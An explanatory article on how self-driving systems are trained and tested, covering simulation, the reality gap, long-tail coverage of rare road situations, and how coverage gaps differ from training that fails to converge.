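# Self-driving car crashes and the gap between simulated training data and real roads

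## How self-driving systems are trained and tested

A self-driving car can drive without a person at the controls. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without a human watching the road. The best-known self-driving cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

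Developers rely heavily on machine learning because nobody can write a rule for everything a self-driving car may meet. In machine learning, a program's internal settings change until its output fits a large set of examples. These examples come from recorded driving and simulation, both of which leave out many of the rare situations in which crashes happen. Good driving in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a car will handle those situations.

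### From the sensors to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans on a city street, a self-driving car's sensors must first detect her. Waymo's cars use three kinds of sensor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture details that shape doesn't reveal, such as the wording of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust.

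In the traditional design, separate pieces of software handle each part of driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes perception, localization, planning and control; many designs add prediction before planning. For example, perception identifies a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and localization determines the car's position on the street. Prediction estimates that she will keep walking and cross the car's lane within two seconds. Planning compares possible responses, such as swerving or braking hard, and selects a trajectory, which is a list of positions with a time for each. Control converts the trajectory into steering and brake commands. The cycle repeats with new sensor data.

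An error at one stage of this chain affects the later stages. If perception mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow, even a good planner will not brake for them. But engineers can check each intermediate result afterwards to find the stage that failed.

An end-to-end model replaces some or all of these stages with one learned mapping from sensor data to motion. The chip maker NVIDIA described such a model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In experiments, the model took in two seconds of images from two front-facing cameras and the car's recent motion, then produced a short written reason followed by about six seconds of planned movement. This took 99 milliseconds, fast enough to replace each plan long before the car finished carrying it out. Because engineers don't have to define the interfaces between stages, training can improve the whole mapping at once, and performance tends to rise with more data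 and larger models. NVIDIA's researchers write that the industry increasingly favours this approach, but that current end-to-end models remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations.

Developers disagree about how to design self-driving systems. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's own hybrid system. One learned component merges camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it are clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo trains the whole system together, as in an end-to-end model, but the system still produces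 an explicit list of objects and a map of the road, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo has a commercial interest in arguing for its design and offers no comparison of crash rates between the two approaches. But its point about inspection is sound, because an investigator can learn more from a system that records how it classified each object.

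### Who has to watch the road

Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed at the same time, but most of them are not self-driving in the sense used here. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In practice, the levels differ in what the human still has to do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes.

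| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steering or speed, not both together | Stay fully engaged in driving |
| 2 | Steering and speed together, in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in driving |
| 3 | All of the driving, in some circumstances | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | All of the driving, in certain circumstances | Nothing, within those circumstances |
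| 5 | All of the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 car may drive along a motorway for an hour without the driver touching the pedals, but the driver is still responsible for spotting hazards such as a stopped lorry. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS). A prototype also counts as an ADS under the order if its maker intends the finished product to be one, even if a safety operator is on board to intervene.

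The "certain circumstances" of Level 4 make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. A robotaxi service's ODD might include mapped streets in a single city, by day and night, but exclude snow. The ODD also determines what data developers need to collect. A company that adds motorways to its service, for example, also needs examples of merging at speed.

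### How a model learns to drive

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters; the versions of Alpamayo-R1 range from half a billion to seven billion. Before training, its output is useless. Training needs examples, each of which pairs an input with a desired output, such as two seconds of video and the path a human driver took next. A formula, the loss, then measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. A simple loss for N examples is

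L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the video in example i, yᵢ is the path the human drove, θ stands for all the parameters and f(xᵢ; θ) is the path the model proposes. If the path were a single point and the model put it three metres beyond the spot where the human stopped, that example would add nine to the sum.

The training procedure works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it:

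θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step many times on fresh batches of examples until the loss stops falling. A situation that appears in none of the examples does not contribute to the loss, so a low loss is no evidence about how the model will handle it.

Copying recorded drivers in this way is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant way to train end-to-end models and say its main weakness is that small errors can grow. Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back from it. A model that makes a small error ends up in a position its training barely covered, makes a larger error, and moves further from anything a human did. Rowe and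 colleagues argue that more recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score rather than examples to copy. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward at each time step, which might be negative for a collision or for leaving the road and positive for progress along the route. Training increases the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The model can learn from its own mistakes, including crashes that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. However, training can take billions of simulated steps, and it improves only the behavior that the reward measures.

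Developers often combine imitation learning and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 first by imitation and then by reinforcement, scoring it on the quality of its written reasoning, its distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. Waymo describes two training loops. In one, its software receives rewards and penalties in simulation. In the other, an automated "Critic" flags poor driving on real roads so that the company can generate better alternatives and train on those.

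Some recent research trains driving policies without having them copy human drivers. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy entirely by reinforcement learning in a simulator built at Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turned recorded drives into interactive simulations and trained a policy that scored higher on a standard planning benchmark than a replay of the original human driving. Both results are strong, but the benchmarks are simulations or recordings.

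### Where the driving data come from

Most training sets are based on fleet recordings, which contain real roads, real sensor noise and the behaviour of people who did not know they were being recorded. NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Most of the driving in such recordings is routine. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched about 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs for the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Roughly 0.03% of the driving qualified. A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, such as what a cyclist would have done if it had braked earlier.

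On a test track, engineers can stage a dangerous event with a real vehicle, use a dummy in place of a pedestrian, and repeat the run until they are satisfied. The physics is real, but the tests lack the variety of public roads because a track has only a handful of layouts and the people on it follow instructions.

Software can also rebuild a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and let the car take a slightly different path through it. The scene looks like the real street only near the original route, because the cameras never captured what was hidden from them, such as the space behind a parked van. Waymo (2026) notes that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. In its tests, NVIDIA therefore discarded any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from its recorded path.

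Hand-built scenarios start with an engineer's description, such as a two-lane road in the rain with a child behind an ice-cream van. They can contain any danger that somebody has thought of. Wu and colleagues call them labour-intensive and inevitably incomplete, and generate scenarios automatically instead. TerraZero takes only the road layout from real maps and fills it with random combinations of parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. It represents all of these as positions and shapes, with no images, so it runs very fast but cannot train a system to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph.

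Generative models can supply the images. The Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes Waymo's fleet never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the same situation on the road is called the reality gap. It is hardest to measure for wholly invented scenes because there is no recording to check them against. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this objection when he asked "Where's the ground truth?" in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026).

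### Open-loop and closed-loop simulation

In a hypothetical recording, a human driver approaches a stopped van at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). She brakes when the van is 30 metres away, slows by 5 metres per second every second, and stops after 22.5 metres, 7.5 metres short of the van. An automated system then receives the same sensor data and would brake one second later than she did.

In open-loop testing, the system reacts to a recording it cannot change. During the one-second delay, the video continues to show the human's drive. By the time the system calls for braking, the car in the video has already slowed to 10 metres per second and is 17.5 metres from the van. It needs only 10 metres to stop from there, so the test records a late response but no crash.

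In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what it senses next. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 54 km/h towards a stationary van 30 metres ahead. If the system doesn't brake in the first second, the car covers 15 metres and has 15 metres left, but it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Even if it then brakes, it hits the van at about 31 km/h.

Open-loop scores can also mislead because they usually measure the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, so a safe swerve scores badly if the human braked instead. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which programs that merely extended the car's past motion scored well without using the camera images. NVIDIA's researchers treat it as established that good open-loop results do not guarantee good closed-loop driving, and they ran both kinds of test.

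Closed-loop simulators differ in how much of the simulated world responds to the car. In the simulator NVIDIA used, the view changed as the car moved, but other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths. A car behind would not slow down when the simulated car braked, which is one reason the researchers also reported a score that excluded rear-end encounters. Waymo sets a higher standard, which requires surrounding traffic to react too.

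### Training in a simulator and testing in one

Companies use simulators both to train driving models and to test them. Training adjusts the model's parameters using simulated experience, while testing keeps the parameters fixed and measures how well the model drives. A flaw in the simulator can cause bad driving habits during training and hide them during testing. For example, if simulated pedestrians always stop at the kerb, the model learns to drive as if pedestrians always will. It then passes a test in the same simulator because no pedestrian there steps into the road.

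Waymo uses simulation for both training and testing, and its driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying model. The company also treats real driverless miles as irreplaceable and checks its system on closed courses, which gives it evidence from outside the simulator. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models "will most certainly lead to deaths". She cited no case to support this prediction, but the circularity she objects to is real. Developers can reduce it by keeping test data separate from training data. NVIDIA evaluated its model only in regions absent from the training data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports closed-loop training on one set of scenes and testing on another, although both sets came from the same benchmark.

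Outsiders can learn more about how self-driving systems are tested than about how they are trained. Waymo (2025) published the criteria it uses to judge whether its system is ready for the road. The developer Waabi has given its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired runs in simulation and on real roads. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles but does not say how many were for training and how many for testing. NVIDIA released the weights (the trained parameters) of Alpamayo 1 but neither the driving data nor the training recipe, as KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out. The papers that state how much of the training was simulated, such as *TerraZero*, describe research models, not the software in working robotaxi fleets. So after a robotaxi crash, the public usually cannot tell whether the system had trained on anything similar, or whether any such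 training data came from real roads or simulation.

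## Why rare situations are missing from driving data

Coverage is how fully training or test data include the situations a self-driving system will meet on the road, weighted by how often they occur and how much harm they can do. A coverage gap consists of situations that occur on real roads but are absent, or nearly absent, from the data. Whether a system has trained on anything similar to a crash depends on how narrowly one defines each kind of situation. A child running out from behind an ice-cream van might count as a pedestrian crossing the road, which any large dataset contains, or as a separate kind of situation, which many datasets lack.

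### Three things coverage can mean

People use the word for three quantities that can differ widely. Suppose that situations of kind k make up a share pₖ of everything a car meets, and that each could do harm hₖ if the car handled it badly. Let sₖ be 1 if the data include that kind and 0 if they do not. Then:

- share of listed types = Σ sₖ / K, for a list of K types
- share of real driving = Σ pₖ sₖ
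- share of potential harm = Σ pₖ hₖ sₖ / Σ pₖ hₖ

A hypothetical test suite covers 19 of the 20 types of situation on its list. Those 19 make up 9,990 of every 10,000 encounters on the road, and each encounter could cause one unit of harm. The untested type, a lorry wheel lying on an unlit motorway, makes up the other 10, each of which could cause 3,000 units. The suite therefore covers 95% of its list and 99.9% of real encounters, but only 25% of the potential harm (9,990 of 39,990 units). The share of harm is the hardest of the three to calculate because developers must estimate the frequency and severity of events they have barely seen.

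It is much easier to measure how much of a chosen list of situations the data covers. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) follow earlier researchers in wanting a measure that can reach 100% in practice, which rules out counting miles or simulated runs because these can grow without limit. They sorted more than 40,000 km of traffic, filmed by drones over German motorways, into ten categories, such as a car cutting in. They checked whether each category occurred together with each of 18 tags, such as a much slower vehicle nearby. Every combination appeared at least ten times, for a score of 100%. Yet about a quarter of the moments in the recordings fitted none of the ten categories, though adding an eleventh, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would cover them all. The researchers leave the completeness of the data itself to later work,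 and a score of 100% on a chosen list does not show whether the data includes situations missing from that list.

### How much more driving helps

Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. That is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States, which *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) puts at 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023. A driver could ignore any single kind in this long tail of rare situations, but the car would still meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average.

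If encounters are independent and each kind of rare situation occurs on average once every 100 million miles, the chance that M miles of data contain no example of a particular kind is e^(−M/100,000,000). For ten million miles, that chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. The data therefore contain about 9.5% of the kinds. A car still meets a kind missing from the data about every 1,100 miles, compared with every 1,000 miles if no data had been recorded.

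Real situations vary in how rare they are, and a heavier tail puts more of the risk into even rarer kinds. Suppose a car still meets one rare situation per 1,000 miles, but these encounters are split equally among four groups. The car meets each kind of situation in the most common group once per 10 million miles, and each kind in the other three groups once per 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion miles, respectively.

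| Miles of data | Kinds seen, if all are equally rare | Miles between unseen kinds, if all are equally rare | Miles between unseen kinds, with four levels of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5% | 1,100 | 1,230 |
| 100 million | 63.2% | 2,700 | 1,770 |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | 22 million | 3,140 |

If all kinds of situation are equally rare, and each occurs on average once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of driving leaves only about five of the 100,000 kinds unseen. With four levels of rarity, the same billion miles covers nearly all of the two more common groups, but only a tenth of the 2.5 million kinds that a car meets once per 10 billion miles. Together, those kinds are still common enough to matter. Each tenfold increase in data covers roughly one more group, so progress is slow as long as a rarer group remains.

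Even if the roads do not change after training, the data can lack a rare situation that occurs in the kind of traffic the developer sampled, because the sample was finite.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses the same arithmetic to argue against relying on road testing. He compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and its developer tests for a billion miles, fixing every problem found. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the tests reveal each kind about ten times and the fixes may remove them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the tests reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, from a few months earlier in 2018,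 concludes that repeatedly testing cars and fixing their failures may never make them acceptably safe, so cars also need a way to detect that they have met a surprise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could justify, even after it had dealt with all the known ones.

The argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which nobody has measured well. Koopman's own slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some support. It fits driving behaviour with a power law, a curve whose tail shrinks much more slowly than a bell curve's, and simulations based on this fit gave crash rates consistent with real ones. But the fit describes how far drivers depart from normal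 behaviour, not how many kinds of hazard exist. Waymo's logs give a partial count. Xu and colleagues reached their figure of 0.03% by using automated rules to select 0.1% of the miles, of which human reviewers kept about 30%. The rules mainly covered named categories such as debris, cut-ins and cyclists losing control, so the figure probably leaves out unusual events that fit none of them.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

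A developer doesn't know the true number of kinds or their frequencies. But the situations that appear exactly once in the data give an estimate of what is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

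where n is the number of encounters in the data and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, take a kind with probability p. It stays unseen through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen probability. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same quantity, and the match survives adding up over all kinds.

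In the example with equally rare kinds, ten million miles contain about 10,000 rare encounters. About 9,050 of them involve a kind that appears only once. The estimate is 9,050/10,000, or 90.5%, which matches the true figure.

The estimate depends on how the developer defines a kind of situation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with motion sensors worn by people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement split the same recordings into 78 states, with fewer examples of each. Merging kinds of situation therefore makes a dataset look more complete without adding data. The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, but a thousand cars passing the same roadworks add little new information. Nor can driving data from Phoenix be used to estimate how many unfamiliar situations cars would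 meet in a Boston winter.

Pal and colleagues extend the idea in two ways that suit driving. Because one example is seldom enough to learn from, they estimate the total probability of all kinds of situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, such as five. They also weight each kind by its consequences, so the estimate measures potential harm. They tested the method on data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions, so its value for road data is still unproven.

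*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats observing every scenario category as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon. From the size of a dataset, the paper calculates a frequency above which every category has very probably appeared. For example, if all 100,000 categories are equally rare, a developer needs about 1.45 billion miles to be 95% confident of having seen every one. The result doesn't cover categories below the threshold frequency, which account for much of the risk when the distribution has a heavy tail.

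### The curse of rarity

A model may learn little from a rare situation even when the dataset contains it. Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Training estimates the slope of the loss by averaging over a batch of examples. Let Y be the slope that one example contributes for one parameter, μ the average of Y over all driving, and ρ the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that sets Y to zero for every example that is not safety-critical.

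1. They assume that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average. Both estimates then have the same average, μ, so ignoring ordinary driving loses nothing.
2. They assume that Y² is, on average, the same for critical examples as for all examples. The critical ones then account for a share ρ of the average of Y².
3. The variance per example is E[Y²] − μ² when training uses everything, and ρE[Y²] − μ² when it uses only the critical examples.
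4. The latter is at most ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), so using everything makes the variance at least 1/ρ times as large.

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. With batches of 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no critical example. The ordinary examples in each of those batches push the parameters in different directions, and their effects never cancel exactly. The remaining noise can outweigh the occasional useful signal from a critical example.

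The factor of a million depends on idealised assumptions. Early in training, a model still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, so the contributions from ordinary examples don't cancel. Later, it probably makes larger errors on critical examples, so their slopes are larger than average and isolating them helps less. Liu and Feng say they chose the assumptions to keep the analysis simple, and that the variance still rises steeply as critical examples become rarer, provided ordinary examples contribute only a little.

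Techniques for rebalancing uneven data usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, but the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to 1. Every safety improvement makes the remaining failures rarer and harder to learn from. A longer early version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), notes that collecting crashes alone may not help, because a model also needs near misses so that training can reward avoiding a crash as well as penalise having one. Weather, road layout, lighting and other people's behaviour all vary at once, so the number of combinations grows much faster than any dataset.

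Liu and Feng argue, against Koopman, that rarity itself is the main difficulty and the shape of the distribution is not essential. They are right about the noise in training, since only the share ρ enters the calculation. Koopman has the stronger argument about discovering hazards. His two examples have the same overall rate of surprises, but a billion miles of testing nearly solves the problem in one and barely changes it in the other.

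### Why simulation inherits the gap

Simulation has these limits too, even though simulated miles are easy to generate, because each scenario has to come from a recording, a crash record or an engineer's imagination. Scenarios built from recordings leave out whatever the recordings missed. An engineer can make a million versions of a recorded cut-in by varying its speed and distance, but none of them will be a different kind of situation.

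Crash records contain more dangerous situations than ordinary driving data, but in less detail. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of test methods, found that methods based on existing records, including police and research databases from South Korea, the United States, China and Germany, did not explicitly discuss how much their scenarios covered. Li and colleagues report that police records miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Even SHRP2, a large American study that put recording equipment in ordinary drivers' cars, captured only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor. These records also describe human failures, such as falling asleep, so they are little help in finding mistakes that only a machine would make.

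Koopman notes in his slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". A random generator can produce combinations that nobody wrote down, but their frequencies may be badly wrong. Li and colleagues observe that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose slippery tarmac, late braking and poor visibility each occur in one drive in 1,000. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a billion drives. If they instead occur only in heavy rain, which affects one drive in 100, and each then has a separate one-in-ten chance, they coincide once in 100,000 drives, or 10,000 times as often. A company that reports only its total simulated miles would not notice the difference.

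Newer methods make more scenarios available. *OpenLongTail* (2026), for example, turns single-camera videos of rare events into training data. This data made driving models more robust in closed-loop simulation, but the method still starts from events that a camera happened to film.

### Can a system handle what it has never seen?

A missing situation does harm only if the system handles it badly. Pal and colleagues express this by splitting a system's overall accuracy in two:

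accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on the rest

where B is the probability that an encounter is of a poorly covered kind. With 100 million miles of data and equally rare kinds, 36.8% of rare encounters are of an unseen kind. A system that correctly handles 99% of encounters with seen kinds and 90% with unseen ones fails about once every 23,000 miles. If it handled both equally well, it would fail once every 100,000 miles. Good generalisation can therefore make up for a great deal of missing data.

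Self-driving systems may be able to handle situations missing from their driving data. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, without seeing most of the hazards they will later meet. Models trained on text and images from the internet can already recognize a horse or a fire engine, and some can reason in words about a scene before acting.

Some results support this hope. In the contest that Xu and colleagues ran on Waymo's long-tail recordings, human raters scored possible paths from 0 to 10, and each model was scored on how closely its path matched a good one. Poutine, the highest-scoring entry described, reasons in words and scored 7.99, while a small model with no language component scored 7.54. Extra data from other driving datasets clearly helped the reasoning models but only slightly helped another type. However, the entries differed in many other ways,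 and one reasoning model did no better than the small one. The test was also open-loop, so the models never drove the paths they chose.

Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. A general-purpose model completing the course is remarkable, but driving slowly around cones is very different from handling an emergency in traffic.

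Driving models have done worse in tests with unfamiliar hazards. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven models on pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for one change, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. The success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. Performance fell most when the car needed an unfamiliar response, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. One model received the exact position of every object from the simulator and still did badly in these cases, so poor perception cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers blocked the road with a wall, in most cases printed with a picture of a road, the scores of all the models they analysed fell from around 100 to zero. A newer model, *BLUE* (2026), had a success rate of 59% on the unfamiliar routes, compared with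 55% for the model it builds on. These models had trained on a narrow set of simulated scenes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that weakness by editing real camera images. It placed a pedestrian or a stationary car on the path the recorded car had driven, between half a second and two seconds ahead, and changed nothing else. Four of the six models tested barely altered their plans. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, reacted most strongly, but 62% of its plans were unsafe even in its best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. Its written reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the braking in its planned path was usually too weak.

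ReCogDrive, one of the six models, got worse at this with further training on ordinary driving. Over three stages of training, its score on a standard benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the safety gain from being able to see a stationary car ahead fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3 at low speeds. The versions also differed somewhat in design, but this is the pattern one would expect if common examples outweigh rare ones. Reinforcement learning offered little help. When the model proposed 32 paths for each of 300 dangerous scenes, all 32 earned the same reward in about three-quarters of the scenes, so it had nothing to learn from them. Only 1.3% of the scenes would have reinforced a safe path.

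Training on direct examples worked much better. The researchers calculated suitable braking paths for edited scenes, then spent 276 steps training only the part of the model that produces motion. The safety gain from seeing an obstacle rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. The model also braked for animals, which were absent from this training. On unedited images of stopped vehicles, with only the car's reported speed altered, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, even though some vehicles were too close to avoid by braking alone. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that developers could cover the necessary responses directly, because there are comparatively few of them even though dangerous situations are endless.

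That is the most promising answer to the coverage gap, but the evidence for it comes from open-loop tests of one model at no more than 40 km/h. The tests also covered only one response, emergency braking, which is unusually simple. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes situations in which every object is familiar and only the context is new. For example, a car should stop and later drive on if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

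A car that can neither generalise to an unfamiliar situation nor reason through it might still stop safely or ask for help. Koopman argues that robotaxi services already depend on remote human assistants for such help. But the car must first detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In *Fail2Drive*, the models only had to stop at blocked roads, but they often failed to do so. Even if a car requests help, an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is too long if a crash is imminent.

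## How a coverage gap differs from a failure to converge

A driving model may fail to brake for an overturned lorry because its training data contained no overturned lorries, which is a coverage gap. In a failure to converge, the training itself has gone wrong, and the model responds poorly even to situations that the data did contain. The distinction matters because longer training won't supply a situation missing from the data, and a faulty training procedure will stay faulty however many recordings are added.

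### What it means for training to converge

Training converges when it settles on a solution that it can no longer improve, as measured by the training objective. When training fails to converge, it diverges, oscillates or stalls, so the model does badly even on its training data.

A loss with a single parameter, f(w) = 5w², shows how this happens. Its slope is 10w, so each step of gradient descent changes w as follows:

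w_new = w − η × 10w = (1 − 10η)w

The lowest loss is at w = 0. If training starts at w = 1, the outcome depends entirely on the step size η.

| Step size η | Each step multiplies w by | Loss at the start and after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 | Converges |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 5, 11.25, 25.3, 57.0 | Diverges |
| 0.2 | −1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Oscillates |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 5, 4.99, 4.98, 4.97 | Barely moves |

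With a step size of 0.25, every step moves w past zero to a point one and a half times as far away on the other side. With 0.0001, w takes about 700 steps to halve, so training may end before w gets close to zero.

People use "converged" to mean several things. A model may have reached a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction and gradient descent stops moving. It may have reached the lowest training loss that any setting of its parameters could achieve. This is harder to establish, because a neural network can have many stationary points with different losses. Or it may have learned a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that makes the car drive well on the road. We cannot determine this from the training loss, because that loss depends only on the training examples.

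Even a flat loss curve is weak evidence of a stationary point, because smaller steps flatten the curve by themselves. Reducing the step size during training is common practice. For example, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) cut it tenfold in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a study of Waymo's driving data.

Training runs that all look successful can also produce policies that drive differently. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) repeatedly trained the same network, usually on ten hours of recordings from the CARLA simulator. When they changed only the random starting values or the order of the examples, the policies varied significantly in how well they drove in new conditions.

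### Where the error comes from

One way to separate the causes of bad driving is to compare the trained model with better ones that nobody can build in practice. The losses below are hypothetical.

| Model and where it drives | Average loss | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model, in traffic like the training data | 1.00 | Unavoidable |
| Best possible settings of this network, same traffic | 1.20 | Approximation: 0.20 |
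| Settings that best fit the available data, same traffic | 1.30 | Estimation: 0.10 |
| Settings that training actually reached, same traffic | 1.35 | Optimisation: 0.05 |
| Those same settings, on real roads | 2.00 | Distribution shift: 0.65 |

Approximation error arises when a network is too small or lacks a necessary input. Estimation error arises because a finite sample never exactly matches the traffic it came from. Optimisation error is the extra loss from imperfect convergence. Distribution shift is the difference between the mix of situations in training and in use. In this example, perfect convergence would remove only 0.05 of the loss.

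Baniodeh and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that has a similar structure:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate, including E, the unavoidable loss. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. The formula has no term for a difference between the recorded driving and the roads where the model will be used.

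### How much risk a gap can add

Suppose a fraction δ of real driving consists of situations missing from the training data, and an error in one of them costs at most M. The average cost on the road is then

R_road = (1 − δ) × R_covered + δ × R_missing

where R_covered and R_missing are the average costs in covered and missing situations. Subtracting R_covered from both sides gives the added risk:

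R_road − R_covered = δ × (R_missing − R_covered) ≤ δM

The last step holds because R_missing is at most M and R_covered is never negative. Training cannot tighten this limit, because two models can have the same training loss even if one handles every missing situation and the other fails in all of them with the maximum loss M. If training reduces R_covered to zero, the added risk can reach δM.

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the simulated training data, and a failure in such an encounter costs up to $10 million. The coverage gap can then add up to $100 to the average cost of an encounter. If covered encounters cost an average of $2 each, better convergence can save at most $2 per encounter.

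This is a worst case, and a model that generalises well will do much better. The limit applies however the gap arose. The error counts as estimation error if the recordings happened to miss a situation that occurs in the sampled traffic, and as distribution shift if, for example, the developer recorded only in Phoenix and the car drives in snow.

### Tests that separate the two problems

Nobody can measure every row of the error table directly, but developers can run tests that respond differently to each problem.

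| Test | Failure to converge | Network too small | Too few examples of familiar kinds | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | High, rising or erratic | High but steady | Low | Low |
| Held-out loss on similar data | High | High | Well above training loss | Low |
| Loss on new situations | High | High | High | High for the missing kinds |
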